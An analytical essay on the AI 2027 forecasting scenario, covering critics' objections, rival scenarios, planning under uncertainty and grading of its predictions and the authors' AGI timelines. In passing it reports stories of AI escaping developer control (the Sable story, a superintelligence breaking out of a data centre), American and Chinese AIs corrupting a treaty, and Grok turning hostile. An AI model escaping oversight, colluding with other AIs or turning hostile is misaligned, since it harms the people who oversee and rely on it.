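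The note that the team added in November 2025 clears up the confusion between the most likely year and the median. It can't answer Lunt's objection, because the title and the month-by-month plot remain. Kokotajlo told Sun that some people take the story as a statement of what will happen, but that most don't seem to. Neither he nor the critics cited a survey of readers, so we don't know how many people misunderstood it. The record does support the narrower criticism that the team disclosed its uncertainty but gave the year far more prominence than the doubts about it.

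### Concrete stories and rival stories

Kokotajlo thinks the detail is worth the risk of misunderstanding because it lets people disagree precisely. If two people each write a dated scenario, they can find where their stories diverge and know when events should show who was right. His team has run exercises in which people spend three hours writing scenarios and then read one another's. At one of them, the organisers taped the stories to a wall in order, from the fastest future to the slowest.

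Writing a scenario can also turn up possibilities the writer had missed. In one of the team's wargames, the players asked their superhuman AIs to design a reliable lie detector. The device made an arms treaty easier to enforce, because each government could ask the other's leaders every day whether they knew of any cheating. Then the president used it to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. The game isn't evidence that such a device is possible, but if one is, people who design treaties would want to have thought about it beforehand.

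A branching set of stories would also answer Marcus's complaint that the team examined no alternatives. Partly for this reason, the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo found most of the entries very poor. In one, life carries on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of a data centre. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. Kokotajlo most wants optimists at AI companies to explain how they will align their systems and who will control them.

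Some rival scenarios were more careful about what they claimed. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) responded to the call for alternatives with *A Medium Scenario*, which describes a future where AI is dangerous without reaching superintelligence. They wanted to illustrate a plausible future and identify threats to prepare for, and they expected to be wrong about the details and very probably about larger matters too.

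The team offered prizes to encourage competing scenarios, but the prizes produced few. The claim to describe the most likely path is poorly tested, because a story can easily be the best guess available when few people have written another. Fifteen more stories wouldn't supply the missing odds unless someone also judged how likely each one was.

### Whether race stories speed up the race

Marcus mostly applauds the aim of *AI 2027*, which he takes to be frightening people into action, but he thinks the scenario has the opposite effect. He believes that its story of imminent AGI advertises OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe AGI is near, and that its story of a contest between the United States and China encourages hawks in both countries to give their companies more money and power. He adds that the scenario favours short-term measures, such as chip export controls, over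 research into kinds of AI that would be easier to align.

Kokotajlo shares the first worry and told Sun that it keeps him up at night a bit. He expects companies to put *AI 2027* in investor presentations and to cite its Chinese rival as a reason for cutting corners on safety. But he thinks they would find another justification without it, so the scenario has little effect on their behaviour. He believes the benefit is much larger, because people who can see a danger are more likely to avoid it. He compared silence to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody in case the driver accelerates.

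His answer is plausible for the leading AI companies, which were racing before April 2025, but less so for governments, which had made fewer commitments and might have learned about the race from the story. Marcus reports that Vance claimed to have read it, but reading it could have made him more eager to beat China or more afraid of the technology. Nobody in this dispute has measured the scenario's effect on investors or officials, so both men are guessing about its overall effect.

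Marcus also says that the scenario never considers working with China. Both endings do include a deal with China, though it comes late, and in the race ending the American and Chinese AIs corrupt it. He wants cooperation to begin much earlier, with an international safety research effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Sun raised another way the story could fulfil itself. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model might learn to behave like the AIs in stories about takeover. Kokotajlo considers this a minor concern. He agrees that companies should remove such stories from their training data, but thinks an AI that would take over because of a story is too fragile to trust anyway. He compared it to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. This is a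 good argument against relying on removing the stories, but it doesn't show that they do no harm, since a company might deploy such an AI anyway.

A warning can also prevent what it describes. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow down, its forecast would be wrong because the scenario had been useful as a planning exercise. The team's goal of predictive accuracy therefore conflicts a little with its hope of steering the world towards a better future.

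### How other scenarios describe themselves

titotal's own scenario, *Slopworld 2035* (2025), carries the warning "This is not a forecast." In it, a corporation called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot that designs hot, mouldy and inaccessible flats. Other businesses copy the idea, experts lose their jobs across the economy, and an AI warning system finally mistakes some escaped balloons for nuclear missiles. The AI never becomes smarter than people, who destroy themselves by trusting it too much.

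titotal wrote the story partly as entertainment and mostly to illustrate his fears about overreliance on AI. He warns readers to be careful when anyone mixes fiction with forecasts. Readers of a story suspend disbelief, whereas a forecast needs critical scrutiny, and a story can't express uncertainty well because its author has to say that one thing happened. He thinks a public backlash would probably stop events long before the end. Even so, he considers his scenario likelier than the usual stories of AI takeover, because it needs much less capable AI and could happen even if the AI is aligned. So he makes a modest claim about relative probability as well as offering an illustration.

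The AI 2027 team praised and recommended *Slopworld 2035*, but said that titotal doesn't stand by it as firmly as the team stands by its own story. His disclaimer protects readers from false certainty, but it also means he loses little if nothing in the story comes true.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a story about Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control, to illustrate one way superintelligence could defeat humanity. They think the outcome is far easier to predict than the path to it, much as a spectator can be sure that a top chess program will beat an amateur without knowing the moves. A flaw in Sable's plan therefore does little to weaken their position. But the story also can't show that the outcome is close to certain, so their general argument has to establish that.

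The AI 2027 team's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 is also written as a scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". A forum thread on *AI 2040* lists Larsen, Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt as its authors. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the proposal as a wish list. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo discussed the most likely alternatives to the plan, some of them disastrous, in an interview with Rodriguez.

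A recommendation differs from all four because it claims that people *should* bring these events about. It still depends on predictions. The plan assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030 and that delaying it would make it safer. If superintelligence were decades away, an agreement to delay it until 2040 would achieve little.

| Scenario | Main claim | An objection that would count | An objection that would miss |
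|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | This is our best guess at the path | An equally detailed rival is more probable | The exact events are very unlikely |
| *Slopworld 2035* | This illustrates the danger of trusting mediocre AI | Mediocre AI couldn't do that much damage | The story probably won't happen |
| The Sable story | This is one route to an ending we expect by almost any route | Building superintelligence need not lead to that ending | Sable's particular plan would fail |
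| *AI 2040* | Governments should do this | A better plan exists, or governments couldn't carry this one out | Governments will probably choose something else |

### Whether planning requires a likely scenario

People insure their houses without expecting a fire, so a scenario can be worth planning for even if it is improbable. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth paying for if:

probability × loss it would prevent > cost

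Suppose that losing control of a powerful AI for a few weeks would cost a country $100 billion. (All the figures here are invented.) The government is considering three measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it would prevent | Worth paying for if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency plan with regular drills | $50 million | 5% | 1% |
| Independent inspectors at every leading AI company | $1 billion | 20% | 5% |
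| A long halt to training more powerful models | $40 billion | 80% | 50% |

An official who puts the probability at 10% should pay for the drills and the inspectors but not for the halt, because only the halt requires thinking the event more likely than not. Turning down the drills because of their cost implies a probability below 1%.

The probability in the formula is the chance of any event the measure would help with, not the chance of the exact plot of *AI 2027*. The drills would be useful whether an AI escaped in 2027 or 2032, and whether or not anyone had stolen its weights.

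The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If the loss were $10 trillion, all three thresholds would fall by a factor of 100, and even the halt would seem worth its cost at a probability above 0.5%. A frightening enough story can therefore appear to justify almost any expense. The calculation fails, however, if the measure makes another disaster more likely. At a 1% probability, the halt would save $80 billion on average. But if it also added half a percentage point to the chance of a different $10 trillion loss, perhaps because a hostile state kept going and gained an advantage, that would cost $50 billion on average. Adding the halt's $40 billion price brings the total cost to $90 billion, more than the halt would save.

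Marcus's complaint about the missing odds for other scenarios therefore matters most for expensive or risky plans. Readers can get ideas for cheap precautions from a single story, but they can't tell from it whether a drastic measure would do more harm in the futures it leaves out.

Some planners deal with this by writing several scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, describe five futures that they hope will inform decisions under deep uncertainty. According to the web version (Centre for Future Generations, *Advanced AI*), the scenarios differ in whether AI research automates itself quickly or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each has two possible endings, making ten in all. A government can check proposed measures against all ten and keep those that help in most of them. It needs to estimate how likely the endings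 are only when a measure helps in some and does damage in others.

Both titotal and the AI 2027 team advise choosing plans that can survive extreme uncertainty, but which plans qualify depends on what "extreme uncertainty" means. Lifland points out that someone could express extreme uncertainty by giving AGI the same chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years. That implies only a 0.5% chance within five years, too low to justify even the drills in the first example. Someone else could be just as uncertain and still give some weight to AI researchers and executives who expect AGI within a few years.

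Even a fairly high probability doesn't always call for a change of plan. In Lifland's law school example, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance AGI will arrive before they graduate could reasonably enrol anyway, because the degree will probably still be worthwhile. But the same 10% chance would justify the government's inspectors.

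## How the scenario's predictions have fared

Readers can now check *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and the first half of 2026 against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

### How the grading works

For each prediction with a number in it, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events had moved compared with the story. A pace of 1 means equally fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. (This is separate from the progress multiplier inside the story.)

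One graded item is the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. It stood at 72% at the start, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The scenario therefore had a rise of 13 points where the real rise was 2.5, and a simple way to grade the item is:

2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress on this benchmark went at about a fifth of the predicted pace, though measuring later gives a higher figure. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%. If "mid-2025" ran to the end of August, a straight line from publication to the prediction would have reached 81% in about three and a half months. It actually took up to nine months, which is about 0.4 times the predicted pace.

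Other items did better, and some had no number to grade.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025, at OpenAI |
| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
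| AI agents sold as personal assistants | On sale but not widely used | On sale but not widely used |
| Coding agents | Useful but unreliable | Useful, and possibly a little more reliable than predicted |

Some of these predictions were easy, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow written rules, which Lifland and Kokotajlo admit was already true when they published the scenario. Grading others took judgement. The scenario said that 2025 would bring no further incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning hostile in 2023, except where users had provoked them. Then xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it and partly on its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a potential counterexample but did not decide whether it was one.

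### Why the average depends on the averaging

The 65% figure summarises a range of 58% to 66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo got by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. According to a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

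Suppose, for illustration, that all 7 predictions about computing power come in at 100%, and that the other 8 are split evenly among four categories and all come in at 50%. The average over predictions is 73%, but the average over categories is 60%, because computing power accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions but only one of the five categories.

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories because they are much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will buy. Their reasoning seems right, and their choice also gave them the less flattering number. But nobody chose the categories to give a neutral weighting, so I would read little into the difference between 58% and 66%.

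The choice of baseline can matter even more. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the team had shared. The 1.04 figure is the right one for testing the model, and 0.66 is the right one for judging whether progress matched what the public was shown.

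The other item is how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. After the scenario came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so there was almost no progress from the original starting point, though there was a good deal from the revised one. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team said this was the main reason for the item's very low grade of 17%.

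### From pace to dates

The team also uses the pace to adjust its forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027, or from 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

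This adjustment only works if events are following roughly the same route as the story, and the pace alone can't show that they are. The team itself estimates the speed only if events are roughly on track.

In July 2026 the team added a note putting the pace at about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, gave 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged. The team had also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had begun to estimate research speed-ups separately for public and internal models. Dropping a bad miss like SWE-bench Verified raises the average, while removing computing predictions that were mostly on pace probably lowers it. So the move from 65% to 70–90% isn't a clean measurement of AI progress speeding up.

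The largest numerical miss in August was public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey the team had chosen. The team thought AI was obviously getting more attention than a year earlier and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. A commenter trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it and the public had largely ignored the attack on Hugging Face. His argument was stronger, since replacing a measure after an unwelcome result defeats the purpose of naming it in advance. The reply from the team's side agreed that someone with no other information should trust the survey. It also relayed a better reason to leave the item out of the timelines estimate, which is that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

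The scenario's predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The team considers the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 section, China's government consolidates its AI projects and pours resources into computing power. The team called this more of a miss, because it would probably have heard if that had happened. OpenBrain also protects itself in the story against criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but the team doesn't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard.

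The scenario also put Chinese models about six months behind, which the team graded "basically right". In the forum copy of the August update, the team supports that grade with a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and argues that the index may understate the true gap. The copy on the AI Futures Project's blog gives about seven months, with the same grade. Both figures are reasonably close to six months, but the prediction was loose and the team graded it themselves, so it was hard to fail.

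### Outside checks

The team publishes its grades in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate them. Independent assessments are less common. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October 2025, found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind the story. That assessment is more favourable than the grade the team gave itself four months later. It is much more accurate for the scenario's descriptions of AI agents than for its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the end of December was still below the figure predicted for mid-2025.

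Comparison with other forecasters is a better measure of skill. Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* erred in the same directions, too high on the benchmark and slightly too low on revenue. Some of its successes may also have been common among forecasters.

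Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives another reason why results like these can't settle the argument about timelines. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect the same scores and a much later date if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. Epoch AI identifies this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. They could agree on every SWE-bench score for years and still disagree as much about when AGI will arrive.

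### How the authors' own dates moved

After publication, the team changed both its forecasts and its milestones. It replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

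These are the medians for AGI. (The April 2026 figures are approximate. They move the January medians earlier by about a year and a half, the size of the shift that the team described.)

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

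Lifland attributed his move in July 2025 to the corrections to the timelines model and to METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier timelines model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help before that point was lower. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

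Three months later they reversed much of this. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Both had concluded from METR's new measurements that the time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. That cut was based on his judgement of one model, and the required horizon is the least certain number in the calculation.

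In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of their differences, Lifland attributed most of this gap to how quickly they expect AI to improve at choosing good research directions. Using Lifland's figure for that improvement in Kokotajlo's model, with nothing else changed, would lengthen its takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years. Their disagreement about the automated coder is harder to explain, and Lifland guessed that, beyond the model's explicit settings, it was mostly a matter of "vibes".

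### The August forecast

By August 2026 the team had grown dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. It added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives roughly May 2028.

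Today's uplift is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4. A METR study gave 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower limit. Putting the different values into his formula gives:

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the excess | Months until an uplift of 20 |
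|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |

(The 3.5 months in the top row is the team's own correction of the trend in Anthropic's surveys.)

So the answer ranges from spring 2027 to spring 2030, even without disagreement about the shape of the curve. In the team's full model, growth can also speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

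Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. Their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three separate forecasts would, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result. Commenters also doubted the revenue method, since a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its engineers.

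The AI Futures Project showed its new overall medians in charts and described the change as slight. A commenter on the update read Kokotajlo's AGI median as November 2028. If that is right, his median had returned to the year he gave when *AI 2027* came out. The same commenter noticed that Kokotajlo's single most likely year had moved later, from 2027 to 2028, even though his median had moved earlier.

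Brendan Halstead, who joined the August forecast, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model had given him 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. Lifland also sets his dates later than the model's, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in 2025, forecasting the superhuman coder for 2030 when the old model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

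The August update also clarified that the forecast dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The team admitted that it had never been clear about this, and that some of its members had been making a different assumption from the one its documents implied. The stated assumption makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down. It also makes them harder to score, because if governments do intervene, AI arriving later than forecast won't count as an error.

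In late November 2026, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no timelines update after August's.

### Slower forecasts

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is bolder than any prediction in the table above, and puts its probability at around 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction should have had clearer definitions and intermediate milestones. *AI 2027* did include such milestones, so readers can check its predictions against events.

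In early September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the August update. That is more than four years after Kokotajlo's date and close to Lifland's from April. But Metaculus has its own definition of AGI, and its forecasters account for any slowdown that governments impose, which Kokotajlo's date leaves out. These differences may explain some of the gap, but nobody has worked out how much.

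Kokotajlo and Lifland haven't converged either, although they work together and see the same evidence. When a commenter pointed this out in August, Lifland called it "somewhat concerning".

### What early successes are evidence for

Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, pointed out that the early predictions were mostly straightforward extrapolations of benchmarks. The later ones depend on a more controversial theory of how AI speeds up its own improvement. Success with the early predictions is therefore not necessarily strong evidence for the later ones.

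A made-up calculation shows why. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that automated coding will lead to a rapid takeoff. They think the world of 2025 and early 2026 had a 60% chance of looking roughly as it did if that theory is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. After seeing those years, they should believe the theory with probability:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 34%

The record raises their estimate from 30% to 34%. The increase would have been much larger if the early events had been likely under one theory and unlikely under the other. But someone who expects AI research to hit bottlenecks in 2028 could also have predicted strong revenue and better coding agents. Evidence on how much AI already speeds up research bears more directly on the disputed step, but so far it is ambiguous.

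The early record supports the judgement behind AI 2027. AI 2027 predicted agents that could write code on their own, and it came close on OpenAI's revenue. Someone who had predicted a plateau in 2025 should now trust that judgement somewhat more for the next year or two.

One wrong event is enough to make an exact sequence of events false, and *AI 2027* already has at least two, the comfortable lead of a single American company and China's nationalisation drive in mid-2026. These errors are unsurprising. Lifland said on AXRP that the team had knowingly traded likelihood for detail, because working through a specific hypothesis is useful even when it is unlikely. Neither event is necessary for people to lose control of AI, so the predicted outcome has lost much less support than the path to it.

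A fairer score would grade trends by their pace and events by whether they happened, and compare both with a simple baseline such as "last year's trend continues". It would also need probabilities. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25 either way. A story states its important claims and its filler in the same tone, so the Brier score can't be applied unless the writers give each event a probability in advance.

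### The 2021 scenario

Readers had one earlier forecast to go on, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then noted three misses. Two were events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo had expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and an AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. The third was a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not materialise.

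Kokotajlo's forecast has an impressive record for something written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. But people know about it because it turned out well. Suppose 200 people had published forecasts that year, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and that forecast would now be the famous one. Nobody knows how many comparable forecasts there were, or how many well-informed people in 2021 would have found Kokotajlo's predictions obvious. His success is still some evidence of skill, because a skilled forecaster is more likely than one relying on luck to do this well.

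*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's forecasting because readers had picked him out before any of its dates arrived, so they didn't notice the scenario only because it came true. He and his co-authors have done respectably so far, though their predicted pace was somewhat too fast. The part of the story that most needs testing begins with the superhuman coder, and Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to say with much confidence whether a takeoff would start in 2027.
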